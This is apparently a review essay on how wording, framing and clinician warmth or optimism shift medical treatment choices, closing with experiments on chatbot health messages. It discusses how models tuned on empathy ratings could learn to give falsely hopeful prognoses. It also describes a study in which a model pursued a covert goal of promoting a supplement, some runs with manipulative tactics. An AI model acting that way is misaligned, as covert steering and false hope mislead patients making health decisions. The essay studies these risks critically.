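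An earlier experiment with 375 students included a version with no comment. For a heart scan with a probe in the oesophagus, which causes complications in 2 patients in 1,000, the average rating was 3.78 after a reassuring comment, 3.43 after the number alone and 3.12 after a worrying comment. The comments also moved ratings in both directions from the number alone for a fetal blood test that carries a risk of miscarriage.

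Olchowska-Kotala expected indirect wording to soften the message, so that "not low" would alarm people less than "high". Indirect wording made no measurable difference in either experiment. Participants rated the reassuring doctor higher, at an average of 8.50 on a scale from 2 to 14, compared with 6.48 for the worrying one. A hospital that chose its wording by patient ratings would therefore tend to choose the reassuring adjective, whether or not the risk justified it.

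These experiments have two weaknesses as tests of steering. First, participants predicted what another patient would do instead of choosing for themselves. Second, calling a risk of 1 in 1,000 "high" is partly a factual claim, since a doctor knows better than most patients how that risk compares with the risks of other procedures. "Sadly" adds no such information, so it might have a smaller effect.

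### "Damage" in a message about a knee scan

The most relevant recent experiment, reported in *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations* (Ahmad, Jensen and colleagues, 2026), tested messages in patient portals. In January 2026, American adults completed an online survey for 50 cents each. They imagined being 60 years old with six weeks of knee pain. All read the same magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finding, a horizontal tear of the medial meniscus, one of the pads of cartilage in the knee. They then read one of three short messages from a specialist. One was neutral, one called the tear degenerative, and one described damage to the knee's cartilage cushion.

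Participants next chose between physiotherapy, rest, a second opinion, a steroid injection and surgery. Ahmad and colleagues counted the last two as invasive.

| Message | Preferred an invasive option | Expected little improvement from physiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (67 people) | 53.7% | 10.4% |
| Degenerative (63 people) | 58.7% | 14.3% |
| Damage (65 people) | 73.8% | 24.6% |

In the "damage" group, 48 people preferred an invasive option and 17 did not, compared with 36 and 31 in the neutral group. The odds of preferring an invasive option were 2.43 times as high in the "damage" group (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 5.06), and adjusting for age, sex, risk tolerance and knee history changed this ratio very little. The difference is 20 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 36 calculated from the counts, so the true effect could be trivial or very large.

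If the effect is real, it matters medically as well as ethically. Guidelines mostly favour treatment without surgery for such tears in older patients, because trials have found little or no benefit from operating. The two operations in the breast cancer example were equally good, but here an alarming word seems to push people towards procedures that may not help them.

One reason for caution is that the study had two primary outcomes and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. A simple correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The result for physiotherapy expectations (P = 0.02) would still be significant, but the overall difference in treatment preference (P = 0.047) would not.

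The sample is also strange. The average participant was 34 years old, yet 47% reported a previous knee MRI and 27% previous knee surgery. About 96% had a university degree, but 93% said they at least sometimes needed help reading medical material. Nearly half of those who wanted surgery said one reason was that the specialist had made the problem seem common, age-related or less serious, which would more naturally be a reason to avoid surgery. Some participants probably answered carelessly. Careless answers usually hide a difference between randomised groups more than they create one, so they don't explain the effect. But they make the percentages themselves hard to trust, including the 54% who preferred an invasive option after a neutral message.

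Ahmad and colleagues combine injections and surgery in the figure for each message, so we can't tell how many of the extra invasive choices were for surgery. This matters because an injection is a much smaller step than an operation.

The experiment shows that a word can influence treatment choices, but its most important limit for the question of tone is that it doesn't separate the word's emotional force from its meaning. "Damage" sounds worse than "tear", but it also suggests an injury that somebody ought to repair, whereas "degenerative" suggests ageing. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their phrase may have changed how severe the injury seemed. A cleaner test would use "tear" in every version and add "unfortunately" to only some of them.

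### Cancer, neoplasm or lesion

Disease names can also affect treatment choices. Many low-risk prostate cancers never cause harm, and doctors often recommend monitoring them instead of operating. Some specialists think the word "cancer" frightens men into treatment they don't need.

*Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information* (Bell, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels and information about benefits and harms affect treatment preferences among 1,340 Australian men aged 50 or over and 1,435 women with male partners of that age. Participants imagined that they or their partner had "low-risk prostate cancer", a "low-risk prostate neoplasm" or a "low-risk prostate lesion". Half also saw charts of how each option affects erections, bladder and bowel control, and the risk that the disease will spread. The table shows how many preferred surgery or radiation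 to monitoring.

| Group | Cancer | Neoplasm | Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, options described only | 16.5% | 12.6% | 14.3% |
| Men, with charts | 12.5% | 7.3% | 15.3% |
| Women, options described only | 27.4% | 20.8% | 15.8% |
| Women, with charts | 17.1% | 14.8% | 18.5% |

The labels had less effect than one might expect. Only one of the eight comparisons between "cancer" and another label had a confidence interval that excluded zero. Among women who did not see the charts, 11.6 percentage points fewer wanted surgery or radiation when they read "lesion" instead of "cancer". With the charts, "lesion" seemed, if anything, to increase demand for treatment slightly. Bell and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken the word as a euphemism for cancer, or not understood it.

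The charts worked at least as well as the change of label. Among women who read "cancer", the charts alone cut the preference for surgery or radiation by 10.3 points. Combining "neoplasm" with the charts had the largest effects, 9.2 points among men and 12.6 among women. Bell and colleagues conclude that relabelling is likely to reduce overtreatment. That seems too strong, because most of the label effects were uncertain and some went in the opposite direction.

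The anxiety scores also fit poorly with the idea that labels work through fear. Changing the label alone made no clear difference to how anxious people expected to feel, even among the women whose preferences shifted most. People may have inferred from "lesion" that the condition was milder and changed their choice without feeling much. Or they may have been unable to report very accurately how much an imaginary diagnosis would frighten them.

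Doctors have a similar problem with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells stay inside the milk ducts of the breast. According to *Labels, Language, and Other Strategies to Improve Communication*, about 20% of cases develop into invasive cancer, and 3.3% of women with DCIS die of breast cancer within 20 years. Yet *The long-term psychosocial consequences of screen-detected ductal carcinoma in situ* describes women with DCIS as having burdens much like those of women with invasive cancer.

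A milder name might make people's fear more proportionate to the risk, but it could also reassure them too much. Participants in the *Labels, Language* survey considered 14 possible names for low-risk forms of DCIS and endorsed none, partly because some seemed vague or falsely reassuring. Every name for a disease has emotional associations, so the aim has to be a name that produces about the right amount of concern.

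### What happens when researchers pool the results

In pooled results, the size of the effect differs greatly between types of framing. Researchers usually measure it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

The disease problem replicates very well. Kühberger's first meta-analysis of framing experiments, published in 1998, found an average effect of 0.31. An update 20 years later, corrected for unpublished studies, found 0.52. Many Labs, a project in which research teams repeated well-known experiments and reported every result, found 0.60, and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found about the same. The shift is usually 22 to 26 percentage points, close to what McNeil and colleagues found for lung cancer. Effects vary with the task, from about 0.16 to 0.91.

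Individual medical experiments also tend to find framing effects. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which fewer people preferred to add chemotherapy to hormone therapy when a chart showed only survival than when it also showed deaths and their causes. In another, people who read only negative figures found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than people who read positive figures or both kinds. Giving both frames is therefore a promising remedy, but in that experiment it had much the same effect as the positive frame alone, so it may not produce preferences midway between the two.

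Health messages usually urge people to do one thing, such as attend screening, and stress either the benefits of doing it (gain messages) or the harms of not doing it (loss messages). In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2013), 100 of the 500 male students received advice to give up bacon. Those who read that eating it would raise their risk of heart disease were more willing to quit than those who read that quitting would lower the risk, with an effect size of 0.40. Kühberger cites meta-analyses that found a much smaller difference between gain and loss messages, around 0.10. A 2021 meta-analysis of 24 trials on cancer prevention and detection found some short-term benefit of loss messages for detection, but no effect on attitudes or intentions.

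Loss messages are the closest the framing literature comes to fear appeals, which try to frighten people into acting and usually tell them how to avoid the danger. The weak results for loss messages don't show that fear appeals fail, because a loss message can be calm. "Not attending means a cancer may go unnoticed" and a description of a mother dying because she skipped a scan are both loss messages, but only the second is clearly meant to frighten.

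A pessimistic message isn't necessarily more frightening than an optimistic one. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents* reports a trial in which 220 participants compared two videos about the outlook for a very premature baby. About 89% preferred the optimistic version, but whichever video they saw first, their average anxiety score rose from between 7 and 8 to more than 13. The subject was apparently so distressing that the framing made little difference to anxiety.

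Studies of fear appeals about smoking or screening are also an imperfect guide to preference-sensitive decisions. They test whether fear can move people towards something experts already recommend, not whether a frightening description of one of two equally good operations changes which one patients choose.

### From imagined choices to real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who weren't ill and wouldn't have to live with their choice. Kühberger and colleagues found the usual framing effect with real payments, though only when the sums were large enough to matter. This offers only modest reassurance, because choosing between sums of money in an experiment is very different from choosing a treatment for lung cancer.

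Wording may also affect people's attitudes more than their intentions. One meta-analysis of food descriptions, such as "80% lean" and "20% fat", found an effect of 0.82 on attitudes but only 0.05 on intentions. If medicine works the same way, wording might make an operation sound much better without changing many decisions.

Studies of real patients link feelings to treatment choices. Schmitz, Engelhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Active surveillance versus treatment in low-risk DCIS*, followed 377 women who could choose between monitoring and treatment. About three quarters chose monitoring, and worry about cancer was the leading reason for choosing treatment. *Association Between Surgery Preference and Receipt in Ductal Carcinoma In Situ* found that, among 368 women, the type of operation they had was associated with their worry about cancer, the importance they placed on keeping the breast,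 their MRI results and their surgeon's recommendation. But neither study varied the wording, so worried women may have chosen more treatment because a doctor alarmed them or because they were already worried when they arrived.

There is better evidence on how information affects treatment choices than on how tone does. Bell and colleagues describe a randomised trial of a decision aid for men who actually had low-risk prostate cancer, in which more of those who used the aid chose active surveillance. The trial shows that written material can change real treatment choices, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an adjective or a label. Experiments on a clinician's manner, such as Barnato and Arnold's intensive-care simulation, require yet another design.

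Wording could matter less in a real clinic than in a survey, because patients often have days to think, relatives to consult and a doctor to question. Framing effects tend to shrink when researchers make people deliberate. But real patients are more frightened than volunteers, and many now read a scan result or a portal message before they have spoken to anyone. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that what patients read first shapes how they hear the later advice. There is a small hint of the trouble this could cause in their data, where only 40% of the people who wanted a steroid injection said they would still be satisfied with a specialist who recommended something else, compared with more than 60% of those who preferred any other option.

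## How a clinician's warmth and optimism change trust and choices in experiments

A surgeon can describe two operations in the same words to two patients but show more warmth to one, by asking how she is coping and telling her that anyone would be frightened. Experiments on labels and frames vary how the options are described, so they can't show whether this warmth changes what she chooses. Researchers have tested it separately, mostly with videos.

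*Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, a trial that used such videos, explains that researchers use them because changing how doctors talk in real consultations is difficult and can be unethical. Actors can instead perform one script several times with a single element changed, and viewers imagine being the patient. There is evidence that these viewers are a valid substitute for real patients in judging how a doctor communicates, but it is less certain whether they would choose the same treatments.

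### An imagined relative in intensive care

Barnato and Arnold (2012), in *The Effect of Emotion and Physician Communication Behaviors*, tested a doctor's emotional support alongside several changes of wording, so their effects can be compared. They randomised 256 adults aged 35 or over who said they were the surrogate for a parent or spouse, meaning they make medical decisions when the patient can't.

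In the scenario described in Pitt Chronicle's *Doctor’s Word Choice May Influence Family’s Decision to Permit CPR*, participants imagined that their relative was in intensive care with sepsis and had a 40% chance of dying. They then had an interactive video meeting with an actor playing the doctor, who asked whether they wanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the patient's heart stopped. CPR would give the patient a 10% chance of surviving to leave hospital.

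Barnato and Arnold varied five things independently, two of them emotional. Half the participants saw a photo of their relative and did two imagery exercises meant to stir up their attachment. Separately, half met a doctor who attended to their emotions using the NURSE mnemonic (naming, understanding, respecting, supporting and exploring) and one "I wish" statement.

The other three changes came at the end of the meeting. The doctor described the decision as either the patient's or the surrogate's, and called the alternative to CPR either "allow natural death" or "do not resuscitate". The doctor also said, citing personal experience, either that most families choose CPR or that most decline it. Widera reports the share of surrogates who chose CPR in each condition on the palliative care blog GeriPal.

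| What varied | Chose CPR | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Photo and imagery exercises, or neither | 56% and 56% | 0 points |
| Doctor attended to emotion, or did not | 53% and 59% | 6 points |
| Decision presented as the patient's, or as the surrogate's | 56% and 56% | 0 points |
| "Allow natural death", or "do not resuscitate" | 49% and 61% | 12 points |
| Most families decline CPR, or most choose it | 48% and 64% | 16 points |

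The photo raised people's scores for depression and dejection by 1.76 points (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 2.94), but it made no difference to the share who chose CPR. So sadness alone didn't seem to affect the decision, at least not the mild sadness that a photo and an imaginary illness can cause.

Only the last two changes had clear effects. The odds of choosing CPR were 0.52 times as high when the doctor said that most families decline it (0.32 to 0.87), and 0.58 times as high when the alternative was called "allow natural death" (0.35 to 0.96).

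The trial found that wording steered people's choices, but it was too small to show that empathy doesn't. If about 128 people were on each side of the comparison, the 95% interval for the effect of attending to emotion runs from roughly 18 percentage points fewer people choosing CPR to 6 points more. That range includes effects as large as those of the two successful wording changes.

The empathy was also limited. Widera points out that the actors read scripted statements and did not otherwise respond to the surrogates' feelings. A doctor who listened and responded to a surrogate's particular fear might have more influence. Chatbots may be more like that doctor than like the actors, since they can tailor their sympathy to what the user has just written.

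### Comforting the person and softening the option

The empathic statements comforted the surrogate without making CPR or its alternative sound better, whereas the phrase "allow natural death" attaches warmth to one of the options. This fits the idea that the amount of warmth in a message matters less than what the warmth is attached to, though one trial with such wide intervals is weak support.

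Barnato told Pitt Chronicle that the gentler phrase might reduce guilt, because relatives would feel they were honouring the patient's wishes instead of "taking something away from them". If so, it would be a clear case of tone influencing a choice. But none of the changes affected surrogates' scores for decisional conflict, a measure of how unsure and torn people feel about a choice, which might have fallen if guilt had eased. The phrase also differs in meaning from "do not resuscitate", because it mentions death and implies that CPR would interfere with something natural. As with "damage" in the knee experiment, nobody can say how much of the effect was emotional.

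The doctor's remark about other families had the largest effect, but it has little to do with tone. It is a factual claim, and surrogates could reasonably treat it as a hint about what usually works out best. The trial shows how much such a claim can influence a decision that should depend on the patient's own values. A chatbot that writes "most families in your position decide against it" could have a similar influence without any experience to support the claim.

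Barnato and Arnold also checked whether the surrogates' choices matched what the parent or spouse would have decided. None of the five changes measurably affected the match. The label and the remark about other families therefore shifted many decisions without bringing them detectably closer to what the patients wanted. *Clinicians' Use of Choice Framing in ICU Family Meetings* (Hart, Malik and colleagues, 2024) found that real clinicians do something similar, frequently presenting one option as the default.

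The one sign that empathy had an effect came from surrogates who had seen the photo. Among them, those whose doctor attended to their emotions were more confident that their decision was the one their relative would have made (p = 0.036), though they were apparently no more accurate. The result comes from one subgroup and one of several secondary outcomes, so it could easily be chance. If it is real, it is a reason to be wary of judging a consent chatbot by how sure its users feel afterwards.

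### What brief compassion does for anxiety and memory

In the best-known experiment on warmth, *Can 40 seconds of compassion reduce patient anxiety?* (1999), Fogarty, Curbow and colleagues showed videos of a breast cancer consultation to 123 women who had survived breast cancer and 87 who had never had cancer. In the standard version, an oncologist described the treatment options. The "enhanced compassion" version added two short segments in which the oncologist acknowledged the patient's worries and offered emotional support.

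Both videos made the women anxious, but those who saw the compassionate version were less anxious. They scored an average of 40 on a standard anxiety questionnaire, compared with 45 in the other group, after adjusting for their anxiety beforehand. The questionnaire runs from 20 to 80, so the benefit is modest, but it took only 40 seconds of a doctor's time.

The added compassion did not influence the women's treatment decisions. Barnato and Arnold also found that support for the patient left choices roughly unchanged. Both experiments used imaginary decisions, and neither can rule out a small effect, but they give some reason to think a writer can be kind without steering the reader's choices.

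Memory didn't improve either, and women in both groups recalled relatively little of what the doctor had told them. But in a later video experiment on bad news about breast cancer, viewers remembered more when they heard supportive remarks. The remarks also reduced their bodily arousal, measured by skin conductance, which may partly explain the better recall. The practical advice from that work is to address a patient's emotions before giving more medical information. If the finding holds up, warmth could help people choose well by helping them absorb the facts, and banning emotional language in medical software would remove that benefit.

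A worried manner seems to do the opposite. In *The effect of varied physician affect on recall, anxiety, and perceptions* (Shapiro, Boggs and colleagues, 1992), 40 women at risk of breast cancer watched a video of an oncologist presenting mammogram results in either a worried or an unworried way. The oncologist and the results were the same in both videos. Women who saw the worried version remembered less, were more anxious and thought the situation was more serious.

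This experiment is close to an ideal test of tone because it changed the doctor's manner while keeping the medical information fixed. It did not measure treatment choice, but a patient who thinks her condition is more serious may well want more treatment. A doctor's worry, like a doctor's choice of frame, can be a useful hint, but an anxious tone that software has merely picked up from an anxious user is not.

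In Fogarty's experiment, the women who saw the compassionate version also rated the doctor higher on several other qualities, including wanting the best for the patient and encouraging her questions and involvement in decisions. The extra segments may justify some of these higher ratings, but some of the difference is probably a halo effect, in which one good quality makes people think better of the rest. A survey that asked patients whether a chatbot had involved them in the decision might therefore partly measure how kind it sounded.

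Compassionate videos have so far done less for people about to see a cancer doctor. In *Preconsultation compassion video to reduce anxiety among patients*, Winn, Grana and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,043 people with a first appointment at a cancer centre to receive either a standard introductory video or a more compassionate one by email. The median anxiety score on arrival was 7 in both groups.

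The null result is weak evidence against compassion, because only 362 people completed the anxiety questionnaire and about a quarter of them said they had watched their video. The median score among those viewers was again 7 in both groups, with 46 people in the compassionate group and 45 in the standard one. The trial is also better evidence about emailing videos to patients than about kindness in a consultation, since a recorded message sent to everybody may be a poor substitute for a reply to something the patient has just said.

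### Equal empathy, different news

*Patient Perception of Physician Compassion* (Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues, 2015) varied the medical content and kept the doctor's manner the same, the reverse of the experiments on compassionate statements. At a clinic in Houston, 100 patients with advanced cancer each watched two videos of about four minutes in which a doctor talked to a woman with advanced cancer. She had already had several lines of chemotherapy and was too unwell to be a good candidate for more.

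In the less optimistic video, the doctor said explicitly that there were no further treatment options. In the more optimistic one, the doctor added vague information about possible future treatments and said that the patient might be able to have more treatment if her condition improved. The doctor made five empathic statements in each version. Two actors played the doctor, and each performed both scripts, so that a likeable actor couldn't favour one message. Three of the researchers compared the videos with the sound off to check that posture and expression matched, then listened to the audio alone for differences in voice.

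Patients rated the doctor on five scales, such as warm to cold and caring to uncaring, which add up to a score from 0 to 50, with lower scores meaning more compassionate. The median was 15 after the optimistic video and 23 after the less optimistic one. For the first video each patient saw, the medians were 19 and 26, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Patients rated the doctor with worse news as less compassionate, although both doctors expressed the same amount of empathy.

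After the optimistic video, 63 patients also rated the doctor as trustworthy, compared with 39 after the less optimistic one, and 73 rated the doctor as able, compared with 50. Overall, 57 patients preferred the optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the less optimistic one, and 21 had no preference. Beforehand, the patients had shown no significant preference for optimistic messages over realistic ones.

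The order of the videos had about as large an effect as the message. The second doctor had a median compassion score of 14 and the first had 23, whichever script they performed. Tanco and colleagues balanced the order, so the order effect doesn't explain the advantage of the optimistic message. But it shows that compassion scores can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the doctor's compassion.

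The woman in the video had little prospect of further treatment, so the more popular message was also the one more likely to mislead her. One could still defend the patients' judgement, because someone with advanced cancer may see leaving open the possibility of treatment as kind in itself, and may feel given up on if a doctor flatly rules it out. These patients had also heard bad news many times before, and people earlier in an illness might react differently.

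In a 2017 follow-up, *The effect of message content and clinical outcome on patients' perceptions*, Tanco, Azhar and colleagues tested whether hindsight would change people's minds. 
The 128 participants, all patients with advanced cancer, watched either the more or the less optimistic message, then read that the patient had done badly.

Learning of the bad outcome made no clear difference to how compassionate patients found either doctor. Their overall impression fell by 0.79 points for the optimistic doctor and 1.17 for the less optimistic one, so being candid gave the second doctor no obvious advantage. Ratings of professionalism also fell for both. Learning the outcome made patients slightly less willing to choose the optimistic doctor for themselves or their families. Willingness to return may therefore be a better indicator of unwarranted optimism than compassion scores, although the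 drop was small and patients would normally learn the outcome too late for it to help them.

Patients in the two Tanco trials were not asked to choose a treatment. *Effects of Prognostic Communication Strategies on Prognostic Perceptions* (van der Velden, Smets and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that included a treatment choice. In it, 1,036 Dutch adults who had never had cancer imagined being a man with oesophageal cancer that had spread, and watched one of eight versions of a consultation about chemotherapy.

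Adding a best-case survival scenario, with or without a worst case, had no effect on how many people wanted chemotherapy. This is mildly reassuring about giving patients hopeful facts, though viewers noticed this change less clearly than the others. When the oncologist gave survival estimates in numbers rather than only in words, people were less likely to want chemotherapy and thought death within a year was more likely.

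Saying nothing about the outlook had a different effect. More people wanted chemotherapy after hearing a prognosis than after hearing none, even though the prognosis made them more pessimistic. Perhaps they learned from it that chemotherapy offered some extra time. So softening bad news doesn't always push people towards treatment, and its effect probably depends on which facts become unclear.

### What a system could learn from empathy ratings

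Developers often tune language models on ratings. People or other models score a range of replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more common. Suppose the score measures perceived empathy and depends on how warm the manner is ($W$) and how good the news sounds ($G$).

$$\text{empathy score} = aW + bG$$

Tanco and colleagues kept warmth ($W$) about the same and changed how good the news sounded ($G$), and the ratings changed, which suggests that $b$ is greater than zero. A model that learns to raise this score can do so by being warmer, which may be harmless, or by making the news sound better. The patient's actual outlook limits how good an honest reply can make the news sound, but a vague reply can go further. The model would get better scores for "there may be other options down the line" than for "there are no more treatments that would help".

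This is an inference, since none of these trials trained a model and the simple sum only illustrates the incentive. Three other findings make it more plausible. First, according to *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations*, the most widely used scale on which patients rate a clinician's empathy counts communicating positivity and hope as part of empathy. A system tuned on such a scale would be directly rewarded for sounding hopeful. Second, given the 2017 result, hindsight might not correct the scores. Third, Tanco and colleagues note that, outside the laboratory, patients with advanced cancer who understood their prognosis less well rated their doctors' communication more highly.

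There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. Developers usually train for accuracy as well, and a rater who knows the medical facts may mark down false hope. A model can also earn high ratings without giving good news. In *Machine Learning to Identify Physician Actions Associated with Patient Experience of Compassion*, a study of 1,025 emergency patients, the behaviour most strongly linked to perceived compassion was listening carefully to what the patient had to say. It might be easier for a model to show that it has understood a patient's message than to make a prognosis sound better than it is. Experiments that train models to be warm and then check their answers test the effect more directly than experiments that use videos of doctors.

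If the inference is right, the harm could be considerable. White and colleagues found that optimism was common among surrogates in intensive care, partly because they misunderstood what doctors told them. Dying patients whose surrogates were optimistic spent significantly longer on life support before doctors withdrew it. Families' own hopes also contributed to the optimism, and the study was observational, so it doesn't show that clearer news would have shortened anyone's treatment. But surrogates already tend to hear bad news as better than it is, and training a model only to seem caring would do little to make it correct them. Raters could reduce the problem by comparing replies for empathy only when the replies state the same prognosis equally clearly.

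## Experiments on health messages and conversations produced by AI

Chatbot experiments resemble the way people now get health advice more closely than videos of doctors do, but they're worse at isolating tone, because an instruction that changes a model's manner usually also changes the facts it gives. Some of these experiments measure whether people like a warm chatbot, while others test whether a chatbot can persuade them.

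### Sympathetic chatbots before and after language models

In 2018, before today's language models existed, Liu and Sundar published experiments with a sympathetic health-advice chatbot in *Should machines express sympathy and empathy?* Reviewing this and later work, Branch and Covaci write that empathic cues can improve people's attitudes to a chatbot and make them more willing to use it, perhaps especially when the health topic is sensitive. These findings concern perceived empathy and liking, and do not show whether the chatbots changed anyone's choices.

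Warmth can also backfire. Trzebiński and colleagues tested a vaccination chatbot with phrasing that expressed empathy and supported the user's autonomy. When the chatbot more often failed to answer questions, this phrasing made people feel less autonomous. Branch and Covaci attribute this to raised expectations. A chatbot that writes "the decision is yours" and then can't answer a question about side effects leaves the user with very little information for making that decision.

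Current models nearly always give some kind of answer, so this failure may be rarer now. It could return if a hospital restricts its consent software to approved text, because the software would then have to decline to answer many questions. A plain refusal might do less harm in that setting than a warm one.

### Clinical trial answers rewritten by GPT-4o

Hospitals often explain clinical trials on web pages of frequently asked questions, and many of the answers are hard to read. In *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting*, Chuan (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could write more persuasive answers. Chuan collected 308 questions and answers from 38 hospitals and health organisations, then selected the 11 most common questions. In May 2025, 440 American adults read either the original answers or GPT-4o's.

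The prompt required GPT-4o to answer with empathy, in clear language and in no more than 50 words, and to encourage people to take part by giving positive evidence, addressing their concerns and stressing what they could do. The new answers needed a seventh-grade reading level instead of an eleventh-grade one. They scored 0.88 for positive tone on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.39 for the originals.

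GPT-4o's answers had little more effect than the originals on readers' views of joining a trial. Before and after reading, participants rated taking part in a trial on seven-point scales between words such as "good" and "bad". The average rating rose by 0.26 points after GPT-4o's answers and 0.13 after the originals, a difference of borderline statistical significance (P = 0.05). Four other measures of attitudes, social norms and perceived control showed no clear difference, and neither did a test of all five measures together (P = 0.14). When asked whether they would join a trial, 35 of the 220 people who read GPT-4o's answers changed from "no" or "don't know" to "yes", compared with 40 of the 220 who read the originals.

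Even if the small change in attitude is real, the experiment cannot show that empathy caused it, because the readers also got shorter sentences, easier words and selected good news. To separate these effects, a researcher would need one version with empathy but no encouragement and another with encouragement but no empathy, both at the same reading level. A hospital that used Chuan's prompt to write consent forms would be asking the AI to persuade patients as well as to be kind, perhaps without realizing it.

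Chuan puts more weight on the groups whose attitudes improved most, including people aged 65 or over, Black participants and people who feared unknown treatment effects. The result for people aged 65 or over is based on 21 people, only seven of whom read the original answers. The difference was significant among Black participants, but the test of whether the effect varied by race was not significant.

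The result for fear is statistically stronger (P = 0.002) and also the most worrying. Fear of unknown effects is a sensible reason to hesitate about an experimental treatment, and the prompt asked for positive evidence but not for the risks. Chuan calls the improvement promising because trials struggle to recruit hesitant groups. It would be more promising if those readers also understood the risks better, but the experiment didn't measure understanding.

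### Conversations about vaccines and screening

Chuan's participants read fixed text, whereas Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, tested real chatbot conversations in a study of 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The parents had children who were eligible for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and throat cancer, but who had not received it as far as the parents knew. On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

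One group saw no message, and another read government health materials for at least three minutes. The other two groups chatted with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. GPT-4o received each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and instructions to encourage the vaccine. For half of these parents it wrote in its usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and for the rest it used a conversational tone and at most three sentences per message. The table gives the effect on parents' intentions as Cohen's *d*, compared with no message.

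| What parents saw | Average length | Effect straight afterwards | Effect after 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government materials | 589 to 680 words | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 821 words | 0.48 | None detected |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 373 words | 0.33 | None detected |

Parents rated the chatbot with the usual style as more empathetic than the government materials, and they spent over a minute longer with it. But it was no better than the materials at changing their intentions, and its effect faded sooner. Fogarty's experiment with 40 seconds of compassion also found greater perceived empathy without greater persuasion. None of the messages detectably increased the number of parents who said they had vaccinated their child within 45 days.

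Conversational style is the closest the trial comes to testing tone. Sehgal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that informal language makes a chatbot feel more like a person, which might make people more receptive to its advice. The informal version had the smallest immediate effect, but the confidence intervals for the two chatbots overlap, and only the informal one still had a detectable effect after 15 days. The informal chatbot also wrote less than half as many words as the other, so differences between them could be due to length as well as style.

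In an exploratory analysis of the transcripts, parents whose conversations centred on personal empathy ended with lower intentions, while those whose conversations stressed outside endorsement and benefits to others ended with higher ones. The most likely explanation is that reluctant parents gave the chatbot more worries to sympathise with. Sehgal and colleagues similarly warn that the parents' own messages shaped what the chatbot wrote.

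The two chatbot groups also had more dropouts, with 72 parents opening the survey but leaving before they reported their intentions, compared with 20 in the other two groups. The parents who dropped out of the trial were slightly more hesitant about vaccines to begin with. The researchers used statistical methods to fill in the missing answers, but those methods can't fully correct for any parents who left because the conversation annoyed them.

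Other trials have had better results, partly because they used an easier comparison. Sehgal and colleagues describe an American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a government brochure did. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session. In a trial across Chinese schools, parents who had a chatbot available for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or obtain the HPV vaccine than parents who had none. This is good evidence that chatbots can change behavior, but it doesn't show whether tone, information or a convenient reminder caused the change.

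In the same team's earlier trial on bowel cancer screening, a chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test at home but had no effect on their intention to have a colonoscopy. A few minutes of text may have less influence on decisions about invasive procedures, which would be mildly reassuring about surgery. But like the studies of fear appeals, these trials tested messages promoting things that health agencies already recommend, so they're a poor guide to choices between acceptable treatments.

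### A covert goal and two supplements

The health part of the Google DeepMind study involved a choice much closer to a preference-sensitive decision. Akbulut and colleagues told 3,189 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India that they were testing an AI health platform. Each person chose to learn about sleep, digestion or inflammation, then read about two fictional supplements. In the descriptions, one sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and might work less well in stressful periods, but users woke with a clear head. The better choice depends on whether someone minds lying awake more than feeling groggy in the morning.

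People marked their preference on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then promoted one of the two supplements to them in one of three ways:

- The control group turned over six cards with supposed user reviews, three praising the promoted supplement and three criticising the other one.
- A second group had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting the supplement. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
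- A third group talked to the same model with the same kind of covert goal, but its instructions told it to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, people marked their preference again. They could also ask to consult a health adviser, or give up some or all of their bonus for a few days' supply of a supplement. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
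|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% |
| Strengthened a preference for it | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Agreed to consult an adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Gave up bonus money | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

The first row covers people who initially preferred the other supplement. The second covers people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted one, and counts only those who moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

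The model instructed to manipulate switched more people's preferences than either the cards or the model given only a goal. It switched 14 percentage points more people than the goal-only model (95% interval roughly 8 to 21). The goal-only model, a frontier model with a secret goal but required to stay honest, strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did and was no better at switching them. The six one-sided reviews on the cards were therefore at least as effective at steering people as that model.

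The lively reviews may be one reason. One called the fast sleep tablet "a lifesaver", and another complained of "major brain fog". The control group therefore read slanted facts in emotional language, which makes it a demanding comparison but a poor baseline for measuring the effect of tone. No group made its second choice after reading only a balanced description, so the study can't show how much the cards themselves changed people's choices.

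This also complicates the finding that health was the least affected of the three domains. Akbulut and colleagues ran parallel experiments in which the model argued about public policy or promoted an investment fund. The table shows how many people switched sides in each domain.

| Domain | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
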